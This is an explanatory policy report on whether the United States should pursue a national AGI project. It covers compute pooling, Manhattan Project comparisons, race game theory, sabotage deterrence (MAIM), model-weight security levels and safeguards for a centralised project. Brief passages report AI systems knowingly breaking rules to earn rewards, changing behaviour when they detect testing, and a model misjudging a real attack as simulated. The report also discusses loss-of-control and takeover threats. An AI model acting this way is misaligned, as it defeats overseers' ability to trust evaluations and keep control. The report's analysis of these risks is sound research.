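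Merging the companies would also pool their knowledge, which Berg and Ho's calculation leaves out. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the testing organisation METR, examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could have helped other developers move faster. So the leading companies probably know useful things that their rivals do not. They presumably also repeat many of one another's failed experiments, which companies rarely publish. A merged laboratory could avoid this repetition, and the shared knowledge might help a company that is behind more than the extra chips would.

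How much a national project would hasten AGI depends on what is still missing. According to *AI in 2030*, it is unclear how much more scaling AGI requires, or whether it also requires new algorithms. If ten times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra's were enough, OpenAI could have done the run with the chips it had at the end of 2025, and a national project would barely have time to start. If AGI needed 200 times as much, a national project could reach it years before any single company. If it needed an idea nobody has had yet, the extra compute would help only as far as it helped someone find that idea. A national project therefore has its clearest advantage if AGI needs much more compute and little else.

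### How far the comparison with the bomb holds

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) notes that analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and even contact with extraterrestrials, but that the comparison with nuclear weapons has become the dominant one. That comparison has strengths. In both cases, a small group of scientists depends on an enormous industrial effort that takes most of the money, and a buyer with legal priority could get scarce materials years sooner than one who waits in line.

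The Manhattan Project, however, had a defined product. British scientists had already estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, so Groves could work out how much his plants had to produce. In July 1945, the test in New Mexico showed that the project had succeeded. Nobody has a similar estimate of what AGI requires. A director could order a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and get a model that was much better than the last one but still could not do a scientist's job. People do not agree on what AGI is, so they would argue about whether the model counted, and Congress would find it hard to decide when to stop funding the project.

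The bomb also had only one possible customer. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* imagines that without the war, scientists would have built a few research reactors over many years, because reactors were expensive and nobody yet knew whether they could produce electricity at a reasonable cost. Military money probably brought nuclear technology much sooner, since hardly anyone else would have paid for it. Private investors have already committed to AI about six times the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The government would be joining an industry instead of creating one, so the same effort should save much less time.

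Customers also influence what developers build. AI companies release their models to the public, whereas an army can store a bomb until it wants to use it. Gibbons cites two experts who find nothing comparable to this public release in the history of nuclear weapons. She is concerned about the harm people can do with a released model, but release also helps the developer, because millions of users find faults and show which abilities are worth paying for. A secret project would lose most of that information. It could still test its models inside the government, but the government does not do every kind of work that an AGI would have to do.

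Another difference is ownership. According to a column in the South China Morning Post, the American state owned the Manhattan Project but is a mere "tenant" of technology companies in the Genesis Mission. That is accurate, but tenants can still build leading models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in rented data centres. Unlike an ordinary tenant, Groves had the right to decide what the contractors made and to keep the product.

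Groves also had no competing bomb companies to take over. To try several methods at once, the government had to pay for all of them. In AI, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others are already trying different approaches, and their investors pay for the failures. To get the same variety, a single project would have to fund teams that disagree with its director.

### What the government would add, and what it might cost

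Electricity is probably the government's most useful contribution, because power plants take much longer to build than data centres. The government could speed up federal permits, order turbines years ahead without worrying about next quarter's results, and build power lines that no single company would pay for. Most of this would help the companies just as much without a national project, and the government already offers them federal land.

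Priority orders would put a national project at the front of the queue for chips and electrical transformers, but until new factories open, every chip it received would be taken from another buyer. The project would speed up relative to American companies partly because it slowed them down. If the aim is for anyone in the United States to reach AGI sooner, the companies' slowdown has to be subtracted from the project's speedup, and the net gain might be small.

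Security requirements could slow a national project. Harris and Harris of Gladstone AI wanted new, remote data centres, because existing ones probably cannot be made secure enough. But the chips that a project could pool quickly are in the existing ones. A government would therefore have to choose between having a very large project soon and a very secure one later.

The new project would also need time to get organised. Roosevelt approved a serious effort in 1941, but Groves was not appointed to run it until eleven months later, in 1942, even though the country was at war for most of that time. That delay is about as long as the head start a project would gain from pooling today. Federal spending rules could add more delay. The Energy Department took four months to choose which research teams would share $293 million of Genesis grants, the same time xAI took to build Colossus. Congress can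 waive such rules, as it has in other emergencies, but it would first have to agree that the need for AGI was an emergency.

Researchers may not want to join a national project. Aschenbrenner's version would require constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave, while private employers compete hard to attract them. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered some researchers enormous pay packages. Many researchers are also foreign, so strict nationality rules could exclude a large part of the staff. According to the think tank MacroPolo, about as many of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China as in the United States.

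The Manhattan Project shows that a government project can recruit foreign scientists. Enrico Fermi was legally an enemy alien for much of 1942, while he led work on the first reactor, and refugees from Germany and Hungary held important posts at Los Alamos. But the scientists believed they were racing Hitler, and few had a better-paid offer to do the same research elsewhere. No comparable group of AI researchers has had to choose whether to join a government project, so estimates of how many would leave are guesses. Fewer would leave if the government contracted with the existing companies than if it set up a new laboratory, since staff could keep their employers, salaries and shares.

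A national project would also end competition between the American companies, and there is some evidence that competition makes them faster. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was under pressure before GPT-5 because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at programming, and because many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI responded by putting more of its effort into reasoning training on a smaller model, and released the result in August 2025. A merged laboratory would have no American rival, so it might not notice for years that it had chosen a poor method, unless a foreign company did better.

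Even the loosely organised Genesis Mission has attracted complaints about favouritism. A commentary from CAFE argues that the government is "picking winners" when it selects partners and gives them access to federal data before settling who will own the results. Selection would matter more in a national project, because companies outside it might be unable to buy enough chips to compete.

Officials could avoid most of these drawbacks by leaving the companies separate, buying computing power for several of them and asking each to share certain results. The companies would keep their staff and continue to compete, but there would be no single, much larger training run, on which Berg and Ho based their two-year estimate.

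## Would racing to AGI make the United States safer?

Racing to build AGI would make the United States safer only if four conditions held. The first country to build AGI would have to gain lasting power over the others, and China would have to be likely to build it if the United States held back. China would also have to fail to steal or attack the American project, and Americans would have to be able to control the AGI they built. Critics of racing argue that these conditions conflict, because the more power AGI would give the country that built it, the more reason a rival would have to stop the project and the worse it would be to lose control of it.

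### The case for racing

At its strongest, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI may soon lead to superintelligence, which could give the country that has it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all others.
2. If the United States holds back, China will probably build it instead, because no treaty could reliably prevent that.
3. It would be worse for an authoritarian state to have this power than for a democracy or an alliance of democracies to have it.
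4. A country with a comfortable lead can spend part of it on safety, while a country in a close race cannot.

The United States should therefore move fast enough to gain a clear lead and keep it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner holds all four beliefs. He wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for a coalition of democracies that would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position democracies held when the Soviet Union collapsed. Michael Kuiken, who defended the China commission's proposal, relied mostly on the claims that China was heading for AGI and that it would be better for the American government to have it.

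Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to a decisive advantage. A country that can destroy an attacker's cities after suffering a first strike is hard to coerce, even if it is weak in other ways, so superintelligence would have to take that ability away. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists the methods that analysts fear most. AI might find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence possible.

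The advantage would also have to arrive quickly, because other countries could build their own versions and keep up if AI improved gradually. People who expect a sudden leap are usually thinking of an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI.

Aschenbrenner considered a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that in a tight race, a country could break out of the agreement and reach superintelligence before the others could respond, and each would fear that another was about to try. In her essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable.

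Aschenbrenner gives too little support for his claim that a lead would improve safety. The best Chinese models are only some months behind the best public American ones, and pooling the chips of the five leading American developers would add about ten months of growth in compute. Spending half of a one-year lead on safety would help only if researchers could solve the problem in about six months, spies did not copy the model in the meantime, and officials were willing to wait. Rendall and colleagues doubt that officials would wait, because the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would pursue the goals people intend. The administration did force two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026, but it was worried about who could use them and did not slow the development of new ones.

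### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions behind a race and try to show that they are reasons not to race. The first is that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage to the first state to build it. The second is that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. A government that believed neither would have no reason to race.

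If the United States believes that a Chinese superintelligence would end American security, China must believe the same about an American one. China would then have a reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, even at some risk of nuclear war. It might use hackers or conventional weapons and hope to keep the fighting limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

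They see only three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and find a problem with each:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then China would not be racing to build it, and the United States would have little reason to hurry.
- The United States might hide its project. But the project's construction sites, electricity use and supply chain would probably give it away.
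- China might expect to win the race and so decide not to risk an attack. But then the race would be too close for the United States to slow down for safety.

Espionage creates a similar problem. If China can steal the American models, it keeps up while spending little, and the United States has paid for its rival's research. Preventing the theft gives China more reason to attack. The remote, heavily guarded data centres that Gladstone AI proposed would therefore reduce the risk of theft but might increase that of war. Putting the whole effort in a few places would also make it easier to destroy.

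Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence, but they argue that this danger is more serious if superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage. An AI that could defeat the armies of every other great power could also defeat the country that built it. It would probably have to improve extremely fast to gain such a lead, which would leave researchers little time to replace control methods designed for weaker systems. A race would also move money and staff away from that work. They add that whoever controlled such an AI could also overpower everyone at home, so an American victory might still end American democracy.

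The argument is most convincing against someone who is sure of both assumptions. A more cautious advocate of racing could say that superintelligence has perhaps one chance in ten of giving anyone a decisive advantage. Both governments might consider that enough to justify spending more on AI but not going to war. A Chinese company could also build superintelligence for commercial reasons while its government was still treating AI as an ordinary industry. In that case the United States would have a reason to hurry even though China's leaders had not understood what was at stake.

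### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Two governments may race even though both would be better off if neither did. Whether they can agree to stop depends on what each would do if it were sure that the other had stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would keep racing, because it does better by racing no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each would stop, because it does better by racing only if the other races. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma.

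Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, give an exact rule for telling the two games apart. In their model, two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development, and one of them is certain to build AGI first. The winner gets a benefit A and the other country gets a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which represents the risk of catastrophe. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains, before paying that cost:

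(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

If this is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a trust dilemma.

Suppose that winning is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country has a 25% chance of beating one that accelerates. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.25 × 8 = 2. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the result for the United States and the second is the result for China. If the catastrophe costs only 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

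| Shared cost of 1 | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Accelerating gives the United States a payoff of 7 instead of 6 if China is careful, and 5 instead of 3 if China accelerates, so the United States accelerates in both cases. China reasons the same way, and each country gets 5 when each would have gotten 6 if both had been careful.

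If the catastrophe costs 4 and nothing else changes, the game becomes a trust dilemma:

| Shared cost of 4 | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **US accelerates** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China is careful, the United States now does better by being careful too, because it gets 6 instead of 4. If China accelerates, the United States still does better by accelerating. The countries can therefore settle into both being careful or both accelerating, and in either case neither would want to change course alone.

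A government moves from the prisoner's dilemma to the trust dilemma if it comes to believe that a catastrophe would be worse or more likely, that hurrying does little to improve its chance of winning, or that second place is worth almost as much as first. Second place has been valuable so far, since Chinese companies have built strong models partly by learning from American ones. It would be worth much less compared with first place if an intelligence explosion left the runner-up far behind.

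Even in a trust dilemma, each country needs some confidence that the other is holding back. In this model, the United States should be careful if it puts the probability that China is being careful above:

(gain from accelerating alone) ÷ (shared cost)

In the second table, the required probability is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. If the catastrophe counted as a loss of 20, it would be 10%. Katzke and Futerman's example gives each country 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. The required probability is then about 11%. They conclude that an agreement would still work even if inspectors missed a lot.

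The same logic can favour racing. In another of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that China is 20% likely to build it if the United States does not, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States would then choose to build. If inspections reduced the chance of China building it to 5%, the United States would do better to wait.

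### How dangerous must superintelligence be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post that a philosophy teacher published on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, calculates how large the risk must be before a country would rather not build superintelligence at all, provided that its rival does not build it either. Suppose that winning brings a benefit W, that losing control brings a loss D, and that doing nothing brings zero. A country should hold back if the probability of losing control is above:

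W ÷ (W + D)

If losing control is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. The post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of such a disaster at 10% or more.

This formula applies when China is not building, so it does not include how bad losing to China would be. The harm of losing does affect how much the United States has to trust China. Suppose there is a 20% risk of losing control, losing control would be nine times as bad as winning is good, and each country would have an even chance of winning a race. If losing to China is as bad as winning is good, the post's model implies that the United States should hold back once it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that China is holding back too. If losing to China is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 62%.

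These calculations depend on what leaders want. One reader objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning far more than the post assumes. The model also gives both countries the same chance of losing control. Aschenbrenner would dispute this, since he expects an American project with a clear lead to be safer. If he is right, an American victory would reduce the danger, and the United States would have more reason to race.

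*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that going fast may not be good even for a selfish country. The post's model supports this if the loser's AI can also escape control. A second project then adds to the danger, and above some level of risk a country does better to stop even if its rival continues.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a gloomier conclusion about a race that has already begun. As the right-hand column of both tables above shows, if China accelerates, both countries bear the harm of the catastrophe whatever the United States does, so that harm doesn't affect the American decision. The United States gains 2 by accelerating whether the harm is 1 or 4. Tan models the timing of the decision in more detail and finds a "suicide region", in which rational countries deploy AGI even though they expect the result to be worse than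 nothing. This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan therefore expects that even serious accidents would not stop the race, and suggests making developers liable for harm or giving the runner-up a share of the prize.

Tan's result depends on assuming that the rival will accelerate regardless and that second place is nearly worthless. An agreement would try to change both countries' behaviour at once, so Tan's model and RAND's are compatible. Both imply that fear alone will not end a race if neither country can convince the other that it has slowed down.

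It may be easier to do this early. Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. While AGI seems far away, what the countries gain along the way matters more than the final prize. If careful development brings greater benefits than rushing during that time, both can keep to it even if the final prize alone would put them in a prisoner's dilemma. As AGI gets closer, the prize matters more and the temptation to rush grows.

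### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would prevent anyone from winning a race to AGI. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They predicted that states would sabotage any project that came close to giving a rival dominance, and that the threat of sabotage would deter states from starting one. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Mutual Assured Destruction of the nuclear age. Two months earlier, Schmidt's think tank had called for AGI "moonshots".

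Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because it relies on China accepting either permanent American dominance or the risk of a global disaster without trying to stop the project. A huge data centre in the desert would be easy to find and hard to defend. They also worry that officials would tolerate a risk of more than 10% of losing control if they thought the alternative was to fall behind. They write that it would amount to "global Russian roulette" if several powers did this. They still want the United States to compete by making more of its own chips and using AI in its armed forces.

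A state that wanted to stop a rival's project could use increasingly drastic methods:

1. Its spies find out how far the project has got.
2. It covertly sabotages the project, for example by tampering with training runs.
3. It openly attacks the project's computers, or the systems that supply the data centre with power and cooling.
4. As a last resort, it attacks the data centre with missiles or other weapons.

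The threat will deter states only if they can see what their rivals are doing and make clear what would cause them to act. They also need weapons that can disable a project, and each must believe it will be left alone if it holds back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, let rivals see into their data centres, and build those data centres far from cities.

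Nuclear deterrence is easier than deterrence by sabotage in one respect. A country can deter a nuclear attack by promising to retaliate afterwards, so it can wait until it is sure that an attack has happened. Sabotage has to work before the rival finishes building superintelligence, so a government may have to act on incomplete information.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), MAIM depends on reliably observing how close a rival is to superintelligence, which is harder than the strategy's proponents acknowledge. Satellites can find large data centres and estimate their electricity use, but cannot show what the models inside can do. Data centre size is also a poor guide, since Anthropic trained some of its leading 2026 models with relatively little compute. A government could therefore miss a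 breakthrough and fail to act in time, or attack a rival over a breakthrough that never happened.

Access to each other's data centres would help, and spies may already provide some of it. If Gladstone AI is right that Chinese intelligence has penetrated every leading American AI company, China can learn about much more than the buildings. The United States may know less about China, which has long been hard for American spies to penetrate. The country that knows less about the other has more reason to fear a surprise, so better security at Chinese companies could make American officials more nervous.

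The trigger for sabotage is also vague. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney (April 2025), argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line. AI companies approach superintelligence gradually, and they use the same chips to train models and serve customers. Even if governments agreed on a line, such as handing AI research over entirely to AI systems, a company might cross it without anyone being able to say when, because AI already does part of that research and Anthropic's business plan is to automate more of it.

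Even successful sabotage might only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An AI company can keep copies of its model weights in several places, and xAI has shown that a large data centre can be built within months. A defender of MAIM could answer that short delays are enough when rivals are only months apart, because repeated sabotage would keep either from gaining a large lead and give them time to negotiate.

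Companies can also make sabotage harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that AI-driven surveillance and better cybersecurity could protect projects so well that covert methods would no longer work. Deterrence would then depend on threats of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. A well-guarded national project would make that situation more likely.

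A threat to bomb data centres in a country with nuclear weapons is hard to believe and would be very dangerous to carry out. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over research that looks harmless. But they think either country might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, if it saw clear signs of an intelligence explosion in the other.

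RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* suggests that sabotage would not by itself produce a stable peace. In its simplest model, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each country still chooses to sabotage the other. Stability falls when AGI can produce "wonder weapons" or when countries can strike first. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or loss of control.

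In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja predict that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that governments would threaten sabotage whether or not anyone had recommended it, so the best course is to make those threats predictable. That is a good answer if the prediction is right. But Rendall and colleagues expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive attack less likely for now. If so, a government that announced it would sabotage dangerous projects might alarm rivals who had not been planning any.

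### Which premises can evidence settle?

No one can yet test whether superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, because it does not exist. The closest precedent, the US monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, weakens the case for racing. It did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of eastern Europe or building its own bomb. However, the United States had few bombs at first and no defence against a large Soviet army near western Europe. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to judge this, much as gorillas could not work out how humans might defeat them.

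There is better evidence on whether a lead can last. American companies invest far more than Chinese ones, yet the best Chinese models have stayed only months behind. So far, money and chips have not produced a runaway lead. They might if AI took over most AI research, because the country with more chips could then run many more artificial researchers.

The claim that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not is partly about Chinese intentions, and there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has an AGI programme. The claim also depends on what the United States does. Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could push China into one. They also point out that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

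Researchers can partly test how well people control AI. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems sometimes knowingly break rules to earn rewards. Leading models can also often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour as a result, which makes reassuring test results less reliable. These failures show that control is imperfect today, but not how likely a superintelligence would be to escape it. Whether two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on that likelihood. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed no such risk.

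Evidence can't settle how much worse human extinction would be than life under a hostile power. When physicists on the Manhattan Project discussed whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton thought it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take any chance of ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman's example with the 10% and 20% risks treats the two outcomes as equally bad, as a government concerned only with its own survival might. On Compton's view, even a small risk of losing control of AGI is a strong reason not to race.

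A government could also prepare without first deciding who is right. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States focus on avoiding a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. They propose making American AI more resilient and developing ways to counter enemies' new AI-enabled weapons. Both measures would be useful even if AGI never gave anyone a decisive advantage.

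## Would one government project be safer and more accountable than several companies?

A single government project would end the race between American AI companies, and it could probably protect their models better than they do now. But it would put the most advanced AI under one chain of command, with fewer outsiders able to notice mistakes or abuse. The government could get most of the safety benefits without merging the companies, by helping several companies improve their security and setting rules for all of them. The concentration of power is harder to avoid, because it follows from having only one project.

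### Five levels of protection against theft

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels (SLs) for protecting a model's weights from theft, drawing on interviews with 32 experts. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs and multifactor authentication |
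| SL2 | Professional hackers who make moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, in guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, and software that lets them use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of security |
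| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, eight independent layers, and protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

Limiting how fast data can leave works because weights take up far more space than a model's answers. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill a terabyte. If the hardware lets out 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need this long to copy them:

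10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁵ bytes per second = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

That rate is enough for a few hundred researchers to read a model's answers at the same time, but too low for a popular public service. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits were worth the inconvenience.

They disagreed about the higher security levels. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, a national project could not stop China from stealing its models either.

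RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack SL5 has to withstand as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and methods years ahead of anything publicly known. A company cannot investigate its staff as thoroughly as the government can. Thiergart and colleagues designed a vetting system that they consider the closest a private employer can get to government clearances, but they do not know whether it would be enough.

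Companies also can't threaten retaliation as a government can. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research, who ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the most important measure. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't solve the problem. A company whose model weights are stolen loses business, but the rest of the country may suffer much more, so the company has too little reason to pay for the best protection.

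### Where the companies stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, too low to stop a determined state. It also lists security lapses at Anthropic. In March 2026 the company revealed information about its Mythos model early through a misconfigured publishing system, and then exposed the source code of its programming tool. In April, unauthorised users reached Mythos through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic began offering it to selected partners. Unauthorised use of a model is less serious than copying its weights, but Anthropic should have made it much harder.

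Anthropic's public safety roadmap shows how tight the schedule is. The company thinks its AI might be able to automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and such a system would be extremely valuable to a rival state. The company aims to make major improvements to the security of its internal systems by July 2027. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October, it had built a prototype to measure how much such a network would slow its researchers, but the prototype lacked the physical security a real one would need.

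Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its advisers include the heads of security at OpenAI and other firms. If both forecasts hold, companies will have AI that can do their research at least a year before they can protect it from the most capable spies.

A national project that started now would also face this problem, because secure buildings and specialised chips take years to design and build. The draft SL5 standard would also make it harder to combine the chips that companies have already installed. Each copy of the weights would stay in a single facility, and staff would move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues warn that these restrictions may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant data centres.

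### Would a merger make theft harder?

Merging the companies would replace several security systems with a single better-funded one, as Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out. When several companies have similar models, a spy can steal from the company with the worst security. But a single project would be a more valuable target, because one theft could yield the combined work of every leading American company. Foreign governments might therefore attack earlier and try harder. A large enough project could also have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies would have had.

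Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, could not tell which effect would be larger. It thinks a merger would protect models better from weaker attackers than from China, which has the skill to get past strong defences and would have even more reason to try.

The government could instead secure several companies to the same standard without merging them. Defence contractors such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin already run classified programmes on their own sites under government rules. Gekker and colleagues also want the government to share secret intelligence about threats with AI companies and help pay for protection that the companies could not justify commercially. Some of them work for a security firm that could profit from this advice, which they disclose.

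The original Manhattan Project failed to keep out Soviet spies, which should also lower expectations for the security of a government AGI project. Klaus Fuchs, the most damaging of the spies, had a security clearance because British officials had vetted him and General Groves accepted their word. The agencies that would guard an AGI project have also had security failures. In 2016 and 2017, an unidentified group published hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA.

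Fuchs gave the Soviet Union knowledge, but it still had to make its own plutonium. Stolen weights would be more like a stolen bomb, since the thief could use them at once. What Fuchs passed on is closest to a method for building better models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a short conversation or a look at someone's screen can reveal some of these methods, which a limit on data leaving the building would not prevent. A merged laboratory could make such leaks worse by showing each company's methods to all the others' researchers. If it kept the teams apart, as Groves did, it would lose much of the shared knowledge that makes a merger attractive.

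### Would ending the race prevent accidents?

Competition has already weakened one company's safety commitments. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not put the necessary protections in place in time. It dropped this promise in February 2026, arguing that some commitments make sense only if rivals match them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security of roughly SL4 for the whole industry once AI can automate research, but the company will not commit to providing it alone. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. A single project could set one standard and would face no American rival with a lower one.

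Safety standards differ considerably between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade and moved it from fourth place to seventh, while OpenAI came first for assessing risks. A merger would remove the weakest American performers, but the merged project's safety would depend on which company's practices it adopted.

Having fewer projects also means fewer chances for a disastrous mistake. Suppose that each of five companies has a 5% chance of building an AI that escapes human control, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

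1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

On these numbers, a single project would be safer if its own risk was below 23%. But that figure overstates the advantage of a single project, because the companies use similar methods and would probably miss the same dangers. If they would all fail in the same circumstances, their combined risk would be 5%, and merging them would reduce the risk only if it made the work itself safer.

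Rival companies can also expose one another's mistakes. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its safety testing had gone wrong, and two days later Anthropic began checking records of its own tests. It found similar incidents, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed since April. In one, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a piece of software would be a real attack if its environment were real, but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The letter also said that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In a merged project, there would have been no other American developer to prompt the check, and secrecy might have kept Congress from hearing about the incidents.

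The episode also shows that companies admit some uncomfortable facts in public. Anthropic said in August that the risk of its models acting against their developers' intentions in important situations was "low", up from "very low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Officials would probably classify a similar statement from a national project.

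Access to government experts is a weak reason for a merger, because some companies already get their help without one. These experts have knowledge that companies lack, especially about nuclear and biological weapons, where the details are often secret. They can use it to test whether a model gives dangerous help. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency worked with Anthropic on a filter for nuclear questions in 2025, and the NSA now helps to assess the hacking abilities of several companies' models.

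A national project might not be slower or more careful than the companies. If Congress paid for it to beat China, its leaders would find it politically hard to stop, even with a comfortable lead. The government would also be regulating its own work. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the Manhattan Project, both promoted nuclear energy and regulated its safety until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974. In 1949 the commission's plant at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air in a secret experiment, and people living nearby did not find out until 1986.

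### Safeguards inside a national project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven measures to make such a project safer, based partly on expert interviews. It takes no position on whether the government should start one.

| Measure | How it would work | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of danger | Technical staff report at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a model shows a listed ability; they can also dissent anonymously | Leaders hearing about a danger too late |
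| Power to pause | Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run, but a longer pause needs senior approval | A dangerous model completing its training while managers deliberate |
| Expert board | Congress gives a civilian board the power to approve or block large training runs and uses of new models | Leaders accepting technical risks for the sake of speed |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team looks for flaws in the safety work, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Staff marking their own work, and false reassurance |
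| Intelligence and crisis planning | An office separate from the developers tracks China and plans for theft, threats of war and an internal coup | A race based on exaggerated intelligence, and improvised decisions in a crisis |
| Verification research | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with a treaty, such as controls built into chips | Being unable to agree on a halt because neither side can check the other |
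| Limits on automated research | The board decides how much authority AI researchers may have and how far they may speed up the work | Research moving too fast for people to supervise |

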